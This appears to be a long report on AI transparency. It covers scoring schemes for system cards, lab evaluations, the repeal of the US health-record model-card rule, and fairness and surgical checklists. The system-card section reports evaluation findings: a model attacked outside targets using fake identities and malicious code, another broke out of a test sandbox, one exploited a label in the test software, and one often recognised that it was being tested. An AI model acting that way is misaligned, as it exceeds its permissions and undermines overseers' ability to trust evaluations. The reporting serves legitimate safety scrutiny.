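| Intended use | 10% | 3 | Main uses, intended users, unsuitable uses |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% | 3 | Types of input, length limits |
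| Implementation and sustainability | 5% | 3 | Hardware, software, energy use |
| Risk mitigations | 4% | 1 | Safeguards |

The paper gives the number of items as 23, but its own table lists 36. For each item, the program works as follows:

1. It writes search queries and collects passages from public sources, including cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories.
2. Three language models read the passages separately. Each labels the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent".
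3. The label chosen by at least two of the three becomes the result.
4. The program applies the item's weight and adds up the points.

Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The largest losses were in safety. Together, the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 points (4 per model) for reporting on deception, or 74%. They lost 62% of the points for reporting on false statements and 58% for child safety.

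The low cost lets researchers repeat the scoring whenever labs release new models. A document that the search misses counts as missing, so the Atlas partly tests whether outsiders can find the documentation. A low score could therefore reflect a failure by either the lab or the search.

The scoring weights are harder to defend. Describing a model's architecture is worth 4 points, as is describing its resistance to jailbreaks. Reporting the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, is worth only 1. A lab therefore loses more points for keeping its architecture secret for commercial reasons than for publishing nothing about red teaming.

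The labels also don't distinguish a detailed claim from one that a reader could check. Suppose one lab writes that it tested its model for jailbreaks, another reports that the model resisted 95% of 1,000 attempts, and a third adds the model version, the settings and a sample of the attacks. The scorer would probably label the first claim "mentioned" and the other two "detailed", although only the third lab gives readers much of the information they need to check its claim.

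### The Transparency Index and STREAM

The Stanford index that Mamirov and colleagues drew on is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its third edition, published by Wan, Klyman and colleagues in December 2025, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how a company builds its main model, what it discloses about the model itself, and what happens after release. The average score was 40 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed many indicators and added companies, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the same companies became more secretive.

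xAI's results show how much depends on the scheme. It scored about 80% in the Atlas and 14 out of 100 in the index, although both appeared in 2025. Mamirov and colleagues found that xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous abilities, and the Atlas gives 45% of its weight to such subjects. The index also has many indicators on matters such as data sources, computing power and the effects of a model in use. Neither number is wrong, but someone who wants to know whether xAI tested its model for dangerous abilities would learn little from the 14.

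The two projects also collect information differently. Companies can submit information for the index, which produces a fuller account but depends on their cooperation. The Atlas uses only what is already public.

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in August 2025, is much narrower and more detailed. It sets out what a lab should report about each chemical or biological evaluation, including the threat it relates to, how the lab built and graded it, the exact model version, whether safeguards were on, how many times the lab ran it, how humans performed, and how the result affected the lab's conclusion about risk.

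Judged against this list, the two September cards have different strengths in how they report the virology test. OpenAI gives the number of questions, the scoring rule and details of the human comparison group, and explains why it chose its threshold and how it treats refusals. Anthropic gives a threshold and confidence intervals and compares results from an old and a new version of the test software. However, it writes that "several" scores on its CB-1 tests came from an earlier version of the model without safety training, and the text doesn't specify which scores.

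| Scheme | Rewards presence | Rewards detail | Rewards evidence that lets a reader check the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Transparency Atlas | Yes | Yes, through the "detailed" label | No |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Yes | Partly, because each indicator defines the information required | Only where that information happens to help |
| STREAM | Yes | Yes, for each test | Largely, but only for chemical and biological tests |

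Even a card that met every part of STREAM would not let most readers repeat a test, because publishing the questions could help people who want to misuse the answers. A trusted tester can repeat it for them. SecureBio, the nonprofit that provided the virology questions, ran its own evaluation on a pre-release version of Astra and got 57.8%, close to OpenAI's 55.8%. This result supports OpenAI's score better than a more detailed description from OpenAI would.

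### Labs choose what to test

A completeness score also doesn't measure whether a lab chose the right tests or interpreted them fairly. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training could run online influence campaigns. The model's score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are sensible, but they would discount any high score, so the test could hardly have shown a problem, even though a low score would have been reassuring.

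Labs reply that they have to design new tests because old ones stop being informative, and Campsie and colleagues agree that a lab's own test is not necessarily bad. OpenAI, for example, retired a protein test in which Astra was supposed to find the one working protein among five candidates without knowing how many worked. Some versions of the model inferred that there was only one from a label in the test software that contained the words "single_true".

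Outside testers can look for problems that a lab's own tests miss. OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking tasks and planted an easier target that the model had no permission to attack, and Astra never attacked it. The UK AI Security Institute then simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), including by creating fake identities and submitting malicious code to a software project. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. No real systems were involved, and the model often suspected this, so the institute is unsure how well the results predict behaviour outside a simulation.

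OpenAI published these findings in its own card, so it doesn't report only flattering results. But outside testers depend on the access a lab gives them. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception. It found few cases of deception, but the model's reasoning referred to being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model was allowed to think. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about how well aligned the model is.

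### Why the same test can give different scores

Campsie and colleagues point out that labs may report the same benchmark with different tools, settings or subsets of questions. The virology test is a good example. Astra's score depends on how OpenAI treats questions that the model refuses to answer:

| Treatment of refusals | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 55.8% |
| Leave them out | 60.2% |
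| Count them as right | 63.1% |

OpenAI reports the top and bottom figures. The difference between them implies that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions, which gives the middle figure (55.8 ÷ 92.7). Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, so it ranks above Astra under one method and below it under the other two. Another reason for caution is that changing the test software can reverse a ranking. When Anthropic compared its old and new software, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one.

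None of this affects the labs' safety decisions, because all these scores are far above both labs' thresholds. It does matter to readers who want to know which model is more capable, because they can't conclude anything from a gap of a few points unless both labs used the same method.

### Whether the tested system is the one in use

A lab tests several versions of a model during training and may switch safeguards off, often because a model that refuses to answer biology questions can look less knowledgeable than it is. Testing a version that doesn't refuse gives a better estimate of what someone could do after getting past the safeguards, but it is a worse guide to what an ordinary user will experience.

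Readers therefore need to know which version produced each result. Anthropic promises to make this clear throughout its card but doesn't always do so. The card describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in one place and more permissive safeguards in another. Its summary of risk findings states that all the evaluations used the final version of the model, but the biology section that follows also describes tests on earlier versions. OpenAI discloses that Apollo tested a "near-final" version and SecureBio a pre-release one, but readers still have to trust that later changes made little difference.

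An outsider who uses the product can't tell whether it matches the version the lab tested. A lab can change its filters or added instructions without changing the product's name, and a different answer might result from either change or from chance. An auditor with access to the company's systems, as Brundage and colleagues propose, could compare the tested version with the one customers use. Neither California's law nor New York's requires a lab to publish the results of such a check.

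### Length and audience

A long card can make an important finding hard to notice. The safety institute's results on Astra's simulated attacks are in the card's eighth section. OpenAI's opening list of seven safety points omits them, although it does mention that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor and that its reasoning has become harder to monitor. OpenAI also published the overview as a separate page, which helps people who won't read the full card, but they will miss one of the most worrying results. Anthropic does better, because its summary mentions that Mythos 5.1 broke out of a restricted test environment to read files during an outside test.

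Other people have tried to make system cards easier to read. Mowshowitz writes very long guides to them, and Campsie and colleagues fit each model's main results onto a trading card. The two formats help different readers, but a trading card has little room for test conditions, which often determine what a score means.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should first consider who will read a disclosure and what that person has to decide. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that has drafted recommendations on what companies should disclose about AI, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include the nonprofit. They borrow the idea of "material" information from financial reporting, where a fact is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decision. Benchmark scores,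 for example, may be material to a researcher or customer but mean little to most investors. Allison-Hope and Wallace conclude that no single report can serve everyone.

System cards are hard to use, probably because different readers need different information from them. A hospital that wants a model for its doctors would look for the kinds of mistakes Astra makes and its score on HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' work. Astra's corrected score is 64.7 out of 100, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A safety researcher would need the full account of the simulated attacks, and a regulator would want to know who approved the release and on what evidence.

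When a lab writes for a particular audience, it decides what that audience needs and may leave out important results. Accounting standards and auditors limit companies' discretion in what they tell investors, but readers of system cards have much less protection. A lab could reduce the risk by publishing short versions for different readers and linking each statement to the relevant part of the full card. It could also let the outside testers write their own entries in the summary, which would make it harder to omit a result like the 60 attacks in 499 runs.

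## The US model card rule for health records, 2023 to 2026

Hospitals keep patients' notes, test results and prescriptions in electronic health record software, and many of these programs now also make predictions. A sepsis tool, for example, estimates a patient's risk of a life-threatening reaction to infection and alerts a nurse when the risk is high. Since January 2025, a US rule called HTI-1 has required developers of certified record software to supply the equivalent of a model card with such tools. That requirement ends on December 28, 2026. The agency that created it decided that clinicians rarely used the cards and that the cards cost developers too much, but critics replied that clinicians were never the main readers.

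The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, proposed the HTI-1 rule in April 2023 and issued the final version in January 2024.

### Which software the rule covers

ONC runs a certification program for health record software. Participation is voluntary, but developers that want to sell to hospitals have little real choice, because hospitals rely on certified software to join Medicare's programs for sharing health data. A law firm's summary, Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

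The new requirements replaced an older set for decision support on January 1, 2025, according to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023). They cover "predictive decision support interventions", which HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines as technology that derives relationships from training or example data and uses them to produce an output, such as a prediction or recommendation. An alert based on a model trained on past patients would count as predictive, but one that goes off whenever a patient's temperature passes a limit chosen by doctors wouldn't. The definition applies regardless of a tool's purpose or risk.

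A developer must manage the risks of each predictive tool it supplies with its software and give users access to 31 pieces of information about the tool, which ONC calls "source attributes". The software must also let users modify the attributes, so a hospital could add results from its own patients.

### What the 31 attributes reveal

The left column below follows the grouping in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a blog about AI in health care. The right column shows how a developer might complete each group for an invented sepsis alert.

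| What the attributes reveal | Entry for the invented sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Who built the tool and who paid for it | The record software's developer, with its own money |
| Intended use and patients | Estimates the chance that an adult on a general ward will develop sepsis within six hours, so that a nurse can assess the patient |
| Known risks and limits | No tests on children or in intensive care; may miss patients who are already taking antibiotics |
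| Training data | 210,000 stays at four city teaching hospitals, 2018 to 2022; uses age, vital signs and blood tests, but not race |
| Validation and performance | At two other hospitals, caught 72% of sepsis cases, and 25% of alerts were correct; caught 74% of cases among White patients and 65% among Black patients |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Developer checks accuracy every six months and retrains the model once a year |

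A committee at a small rural hospital where half the patients are over 75, for example, could use this card to assess the alert before switching it on. All the training data came from city teaching hospitals, so the committee should first test the alert on its own past records. In the developer's tests, three of every four alerts were false alarms, which helps the committee estimate how many extra patients its nurses would have to assess. The committee should also ask the developer why the alert missed 35% of sepsis cases among Black patients but 26% among White patients.

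A nurse who receives an alert has to decide whether the patient has sepsis. Knowing who paid for the model or which years its training data cover won't help much with that decision. The warning about intensive care matters to patients, but the hospital can act on it once, by switching the alert off in those wards.

Researchers had designed similar cards before the rule. In 2020, a team at Duke University published Model Facts, a one-page label that resembles a drug information sheet, and filled it in for a sepsis model at Duke University Hospital. The label describes the model's purpose, the patients it suits, its test results and how staff should use it. It warns against using the model in intensive care, or at another hospital, without further evaluation. The Duke team designed the label for clinicians, so it was reasonable for ONC to ask whether clinicians read such documents.

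The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, has its own version, called the applied model card. The coalition put the card into use at 36 health systems in 2025, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial, according to a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026). A shared format makes tools easier to compare because each developer answers the same questions in the same order.

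### The proposal to remove the cards

When ONC adopted HTI-1, it cited two of President Biden's executive orders, one on racial equity and one on AI safety. President Trump revoked both in January 2025 and ordered agencies to review actions they had taken under the AI order. ONC had proposed the model cards six months before Biden signed the AI order, but it acknowledged that the two shared many aims.

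On December 29, 2025, the office, then named ASTP/ONC, published a proposed package of deregulatory changes called HTI-5. It would have removed both the source attributes and the risk management requirement (ASTP/ONC, 2025). ONC gave four reasons for the proposal besides complying with Trump's order. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answered each of them in the state's letter of February 27, 2026.

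| ONC's reason | Evidence in the proposal | California's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes | A letter from a developers' trade association, and a lack of public evidence that anyone used them | Health providers told the state's investigators that they need clear, full information from developers |
| The expected benefits have not appeared | A lack of published research showing that hospitals evaluate or use AI better | If the cards are hard to use, ONC should improve them |
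| Certified developers face duties that other technology companies do not | The same letter | Certified products are so common that their standards influence the whole industry |
| The duties hold back innovation | Reports from developers | Hospitals adopt tools they trust more readily, and ONC ignored the burden on hospitals |

ONC wrote that it had "no publicly available evidence indicating that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute. The evidence for this statement is thin, because hospitals had no duty to publish records of who had read a card, and the proposal contains no usage counts. ONC did use counts elsewhere in the proposal to justify removing a function that filters quality data. It reported that only 71 certified products had that function, compared with 340 that had related ones.

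The timing also weakens ONC's case. Developers began to supply the cards in January 2025, and ONC proposed to remove them before the year ended. The trade association's letter about clinicians is dated April 16, 2025, 15 weeks after the requirement began. Researchers would have needed longer than that to follow hospitals' decisions about new tools, let alone publish the results.

### The final rule and its date

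ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on October 26, 2026, and published it in the Federal Register two days later. The rule removes 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). ONC had proposed removing 34. It kept the decision support criterion but dropped the source attributes and the risk management requirement.

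GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of the rule for Congress, gives the effective date as December 28, 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on January 1, 2027. The changes to the cards almost certainly take effect on the December date, because ONC had proposed to make them as soon as the rule took effect, and Nonalgorithmic reports that both requirements end on December 28. Developers must comply with both requirements until then.

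According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's final reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter, reports that ONC also said it had seen no benefits that justified the cost and that the requirements affected a fairly small group of developers. Neither account gives a figure for how often anyone opened a card.

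The department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. This is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year from 2027 onwards, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The figure covers the whole rule, which changes 21 criteria, so it doesn't show how much developers spent on the cards, although *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026) mentions it straight after their removal.

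ONC expects some of the savings to help hospitals too. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), predicts that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give providers more choice. This could happen, since a small developer may struggle to pay for documentation that a large one can easily afford, but more choice helps hospitals only if they can tell good tools from bad ones.

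The developers' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. According to Nonalgorithmic, most people who commented on the cards had opposed removing them. Some argued that the real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. ONC acknowledged that transparency has value but removed the requirement.

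ONC responded differently to objections about privacy and security. It had proposed to remove all 13 criteria on those subjects, but kept them after providers warned that they would have to check for themselves whether software had the necessary protections. Small and rural providers were especially worried because they have the least power to demand such features in a contract.

Gayed defends the distinction by arguing that buyers can't easily verify security, whereas the market can settle how developers explain their AI. This is unconvincing, because a hospital can't easily verify what data a developer used to train a model either. A better defence is that a security failure can expose every patient's records, while a hospital can switch off a bad alert. But staff first have to discover that the alert is bad, and the cards could help them do that.

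### What low use at the bedside would show

Low use at the bedside is weak evidence about the value of a model card meant for a committee. Suppose a hospital's sepsis alert goes off 20,000 times in a year and staff open its card only 10 times, always while a committee is deciding where to use the alert. If those readings persuaded the committee to keep the alert out of intensive care, the card affected every patient later treated there. The count would be the same if the committee had skimmed the card and ignored it.

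A log of who opened each card, and when, would be more informative. If it showed that hospitals routinely switched on new tools before anyone had opened their cards, that would be good evidence that the cards weren't working, although some committees might have read copies outside the software. ONC's statement about use covers administrators as well as doctors and nurses. It would be important if it were based on such logs, but it is based only on the absence of public evidence.

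In HTI-1, ONC estimated that the policy could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, because hospitals would purchase more sensitive models. For example, if a hospital with 400 sepsis cases a year replaced an alert that catches 60% of them with one that catches 75%, it would catch 60 more cases a year, even if none of its nurses ever opened a model card.

It also matters who reads a model card. A 2019 study in *Science*, cited in California's letter, examined an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm treated high healthcare costs as a sign of high medical need. Black patients tend to have less access to care and so cost less, which led the algorithm to underestimate their needs. An analyst who read on a card that the algorithm predicted costs might have noticed the problem before the hospital used the algorithm, while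 a doctor who saw only a patient's risk score would have had little chance of noticing it.

If clinicians ignore the cards, that supports a smaller change than the one ONC made. Gayed describes the cards as screens that developers had to build for clinicians and keep up to date. If the main readers are a few committee members, a developer could send them a document instead of maintaining a screen, which would reduce the cost without withholding the information. Low readership is also no argument against the risk management requirement, because developers can find and fix faults whether or not clinicians read about them.

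ONC's complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. A hospital comparing a certified developer's sepsis alert with an uncertified company's might receive a model card only for the certified one. The developer that disclosed its tool's weaknesses could then lose the sale to a company that disclosed nothing. ONC says it lacks the authority to apply one policy to all such tools. California is probably right that standards for certified software influence the wider market, but that does little to help a developer whose competitors don't follow them.

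### Evidence about purchasing

In August 2022, the California attorney general's office began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic disparities in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally couldn't see how the vendor had built its models, and said vendors often treated important details as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but didn't report checking whether this affected bias.

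These answers support the claim that hospitals need more information when they buy software, but they don't show that the cards met that need. The inquiry began more than two years before developers had to supply cards, and the letter includes no example of a hospital that rejected, limited or replaced a tool because of a card. It also doesn't include the number of hospitals that replied.

The letter also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, which collected more than 150 responses from its members. About 90% rated AI transparency as important. The respondents included technology companies and academics as well as health systems, and all had joined a group that promotes responsible AI, so they may well value transparency more than the average hospital does. People can also consider information important without reading it.

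The adoption of the coalition's card by 36 health systems is better evidence of demand than survey answers, because adopting a card takes more effort than answering a survey. It does not show whether the health systems made better choices with the cards.

In 2021, outside researchers published a test of a widely used sepsis model made by Epic, a large supplier of health record software. Epic overhauled the model in 2022 after criticism of its false alarms. This suggests that publishing information about a model's performance can put pressure on its developer to improve it. However, a card under HTI-1 is the developer's own account, not an independent check.

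Neither side has therefore shown how the cards affected purchasing. Researchers could compare the choices hospital committees make with and without cards. They could also check committee minutes from 2025 and 2026 to see whether members asked for different safeguards after reading a card.

### Whether other regulators cover the same ground

ONC's argument that other authorities deal with algorithm safety is only partly right. The FDA regulates some medical software as devices, but Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the decision tools inside record software fall outside FDA review, so hospitals can't assume that the FDA has examined the tools they switch on.

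The federal rule against discrimination under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies more widely. It requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A hospital often doesn't know which inputs the developer chose. Under HTI-1, it could look for them in the model card. After December 28, the duty will remain, but the hospital will have to persuade the developer to provide the information.

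California argues that hospitals will also find it harder to follow state law. Its letter says the University of California San Francisco found bias in a model that predicted missed appointments. Staff used the predictions to decide which appointments to double-book, and they double-booked patients from poor and marginalised groups more often than others. The attorney general says that creating such obstacles for patients because a model predicts they are likely to miss appointments could be illegal under Californian law.

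### What hospitals must now obtain by contract

Developers can keep providing the cards voluntarily. According to Yesil, who cites no source, Epic has promised to do so. A voluntary card is still useful, but the developer can shorten it or stop updating it at any time, so hospitals that depend on the information need a contractual right to it.

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and ask for them again with every model update. Without the update clause, a hospital could be left with a card for an old version. A good contract would also cover several related points:

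- *Inputs.* The developer should list any that measure the characteristics covered by Section 1557.
- *Monitoring.* The contract should specify who checks the tool's accuracy, how often, and how soon the developer must report a problem.
- *Local testing.* The hospital should have permission to run the tool on its own past records before it uses the tool on patients.
- *Accuracy of the card.* The developer should be liable for false statements. In 2024, Texas reached a settlement with a health AI company over false claims about its products.

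Hospitals also need to keep their own records of how often staff override an alert, because even a complete model card describes performance somewhere else. Nonalgorithmic illustrates their value with a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). This isn't necessarily an error rate, since the system may be meant to leave difficult cases to people. But it shows how much the outcome depended on human review, which a card written before the pilot could not have included.

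Contracts will work best for large hospital groups, which can afford specialist lawyers and which developers want to keep as customers. A rural hospital with one possible supplier may have to accept the standard terms, and a hospital partway through a long contract may have to wait until it is renewed. Such hospitals could ask for the Coalition for Health AI's card, since a developer that has already completed it for a large customer can send it to a small one with almost no extra work. They should also save copies of the cards in their current software before December 28, while developers still have to provide them.

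## Fairness checklists for AI teams

A fairness checklist tries to influence a team's choices about an AI system while the team can still change its data, redesign the model or drop the project. A hospital or bank reads a model card only after the developer has made most of those choices. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers at Microsoft wrote such a checklist with help from people who build AI systems. The result, Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, is one of only two validated tools that Kuehnert and colleagues found to cover every stage of the lifecycle.

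Madaio and colleagues wanted practitioners' help because other professions had often misused or ignored checklists that outsiders wrote for them. Aircraft manufacturers, for example, often wrote the lists for pilots, and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots missed critical actions because they skipped items that seemed redundant or ran several items together. The researchers found few existing AI checklists that practitioners had helped design.

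### How practitioners helped to write the list

The researchers recruited 48 people from 12 companies, who worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. They advertised on mailing lists and social media, emailed contacts at technology companies and asked people to pass the invitation on. Fifteen participants were product or program managers, 13 were data scientists or machine learning engineers, and the rest included designers, software engineers and consultants.

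The work began with 14 interviews about how teams dealt with fairness and what they wanted from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a list from existing checklists and earlier research. In eight workshops, 19 practitioners criticised the draft. They used sticky notes to suggest changes, additions and removals, and coloured dots to mark items their team would find especially easy or hard. The researchers revised the list and held 19 more workshops with 21 people, where they also showed storyboards of how a company might introduce it. In one storyboard, a product manager adapts the list, shares it with the team and makes sure people use it.

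Participants said that fairness work usually depended on someone happening to notice a problem. One felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" because there was no set point for raising concerns. Others worried that speaking up would damage their careers. They thought a checklist could help because a person who raises an item on an official list is only following the process.

They also said teams would neglect a checklist that didn't fit their existing meetings and reviews, so the researchers arranged the items by stage of work instead of by ethical principle. They said teams would need to adapt the items to their own product and would want templates and worked examples. Several managers said they couldn't justify the time unless fairness counted towards the measures the company judged them on.

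Participants expected particular trouble with getting feedback from the people a system affects and with monitoring fairness after launch. Their teams tracked revenue and speed after launch, but typically not fairness. The researchers kept both tasks in the checklist, hoping they would push organisations to change.

The study is good evidence of what practitioners want, although people who volunteer for fairness research probably care more about fairness than their colleagues do. Participants commented on the checklist items without using them on a project, so the study doesn't show whether the checklist makes AI fairer. Madaio and colleagues planned to test that in pilot studies with teams.

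### What the list contains

Madaio's *AI Fairness Checklist* divides the work into six stages and suggests points in each when a team could stop to go through the items. The table gives one shortened item for each stage.

| Stage | When a team might pause | Example of an item |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Meeting to approve a product idea | Consider whether the system should exist and whether it should use AI |
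| Define | Design review | Define fairness criteria and the acceptable deviation from them |
| Prototype | Go or no-go discussion | Test with varied users and break the results down by group |
| Build | Review before shipping | Assess the production system against the fairness criteria |
| Launch | Final review before launch | Establish a process for deciding when to roll back or shut down |
| Evolve | Regular product review | Monitor whether the system still meets the criteria |

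For the invented loan model from earlier sections, the vendor's team has to consider at the "envision" stage which groups the system could harm and who gains or loses power from it. An adequate answer would be more specific than "We considered all applicants." It would record that the model might refuse young people for their short credit histories even though they would have repaid. It would add that the bank gains faster decisions while loan officers lose discretion, and that the vendor would accept slightly lower accuracy to reduce wrongful refusals.

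At the "define" stage, the team could decide that, among applicants who would repay, the refusal rate for people under 25 may exceed the rate for older people by at most three percentage points. It should also specify the test data and write down its assumptions. One assumption, that past borrowers resemble past rejected applicants, is weak because nobody observed whether the rejected applicants could have repaid.

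The prototype refuses 22 of every 100 creditworthy young applicants and 12 of every 100 older ones, so it misses the target by seven percentage points. Under the checklist, the team must revise the model or, if it can't, document why, make contingency plans and consider abandoning the project.

A good answer for the "evolve" stage would be more specific than "We will monitor fairness." It would state who checks the gap each month, how large a gap triggers action, and what the bank will do if it withdraws the model, such as sending all applications to loan officers.

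Madaio and colleagues left out specific fairness criteria and numerical thresholds, partly because participants feared that teams would game them. But this lets a team set itself an easy target. The loan team, for example, could have passed by allowing a gap of 15 points. The order of the stages offers some protection, since a team that writes down its criterion before it sees any results can't choose one to fit them.

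### Confirming an action or starting a discussion

Some checklist items keep people from forgetting a step they already know they should take. Before an operation, for instance, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm that the patient is wearing a working oxygen monitor. Most items on the Microsoft list are useful because of the discussion they prompt, since nobody can tell in advance what a team will find when it scrutinises its plans for possible harms.

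Most of the AI checklists that Madaio and colleagues reviewed in 2020 consisted of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a process for assessing risks. They argued that this format makes a complex decision look like simple compliance. They preferred the approach used in structural engineering, where checklists are a way to make sure the people involved have met and discussed what could go wrong.

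The EU's 2020 *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI) is closer to the confirming kind. It follows the seven requirements in the European Commission's ethics guidelines, such as transparency and accountability. Many of its questions begin with "Did you", so a team can answer yes or no. One question is whether the team has a way for people to flag bias or poor performance. The loan vendor could truthfully answer yes after setting up an email address that nobody reads. The matching Microsoft item requires the team to establish how it will respond to comments or escalate them.

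ALTAI is meant for people from several disciplines to work through together, and a team that uses it this way may have just as good a discussion as one that uses the Microsoft list. Yes-or-no answers also let a manager see at once which steps a team has missed, whereas someone has to read several pages of discussion notes to judge whether they are any good.

The Responsible Handover framework, from the charity Sense about Science, is a list of questions for a conversation between the person offering an AI tool and the person adopting it. The charity had published a version by October 2024, when it appeared in the NHS R&D Forum's *Responsible Handover of AI Framework and Guidance* (2024). Duckett's *Scientists publish handover script to guard against AI technology harm* gives an example of the problem the framework addresses. A statistician passes a tool to a researcher without explaining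 the assumptions behind it. The researcher tests it less rigorously than they could and passes it to an app developer, again leaving out information. By the time a clinician uses the tool on patients, much of what the statistician knew about its limits has been lost. According to IES's *Responsible Handover of AI* (2025), people are especially likely to miss these conversations when a tool gains many new users or when the two sides have very different technical expertise.

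The questions cover the tool's purpose, data, assumptions, performance and documentation. Many can be answered yes or no, but they are harder to dismiss when the other party is present. The bank's credit-risk officer could ask the loan vendor who will fix the model if its performance drops, and what happens if nobody can. If the vendor answered only that it had a plan, the officer could ask to see it. When a team fills in the Microsoft list by itself, nobody else is there to ask follow-up questions.

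The framework ends with the question of whether the parties are confident that the handover is responsible, but has no rule for deciding. A framework of the same name, for people who review medical research, does have one. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, describe three possible decisions: proceed, proceed with mitigations, or do not proceed. Reviewers should not proceed if, for example, they can't adequately reduce the risks or nobody has validated the tool for the proposed use. They should also consider stopping if the developer doesn't respond to questions. Rules like these make a discussion more likely to end in a decision that someone else can check.

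### The evidence from surgery

Proposals for AI checklists often cite surgery, where researchers have measured patient outcomes. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. Surgical teams went through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. The study compared patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with those who had surgery afterwards.

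The results encouraged hospitals around the world to adopt similar lists. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied what happened when a whole province did so in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They asked every acute care hospital when it adopted a checklist and used health records to compare the periods before and after. The Ontario figures below come from NEJM Journal Watch and Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World*.

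| | WHO trial sites | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101 |
| Operations | 3,733 before, 3,955 after | More than 100,000 in each three-month period |
| Source of results | Trained staff who followed patients for up to 30 days in hospital | Administrative health records |
| Patients with complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, no significant change after |

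Neither study assigned the checklist at random, so other changes could have affected the results. Haynes and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have taken more care because they knew about the study, but the improvement was much the same whether or not an observer was in the operating room. They also kept the study under a year so that long-term trends were unlikely to explain such a large drop.

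Results from individual hospitals suggest that the checklist worked in more than one way, if it worked at all. At one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and infections at the site of surgery fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The fall in infections is enough to account for the hospital's entire drop in complications. At another hospital, staff were already completing all six safety steps the researchers tracked for 94% of patients. That figure hardly changed, yet complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain this, but so could something unrelated to the checklist.

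One plausible reason Ontario saw no improvement is that some hospitals completed the form without doing what was on it. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, which includes remarks from an editorial by Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, casts doubt on hospitals' claims that they always used the list. Ontario also had less room to improve, because its death rate before the checklist was already less than half that of the WHO sites. Even in the WHO study, the fall in deaths at hospitals in high-income countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not statistically significant.

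The WHO sites also received much more support. Each had a local project leader, the backing of hospital management and a full-time data collector. The researchers told each local leader where the hospital was falling short, helped with training and let staff adjust the list to fit their routine. The trial therefore tested a whole improvement programme, and its results can't be credited to the 19-item checklist alone.

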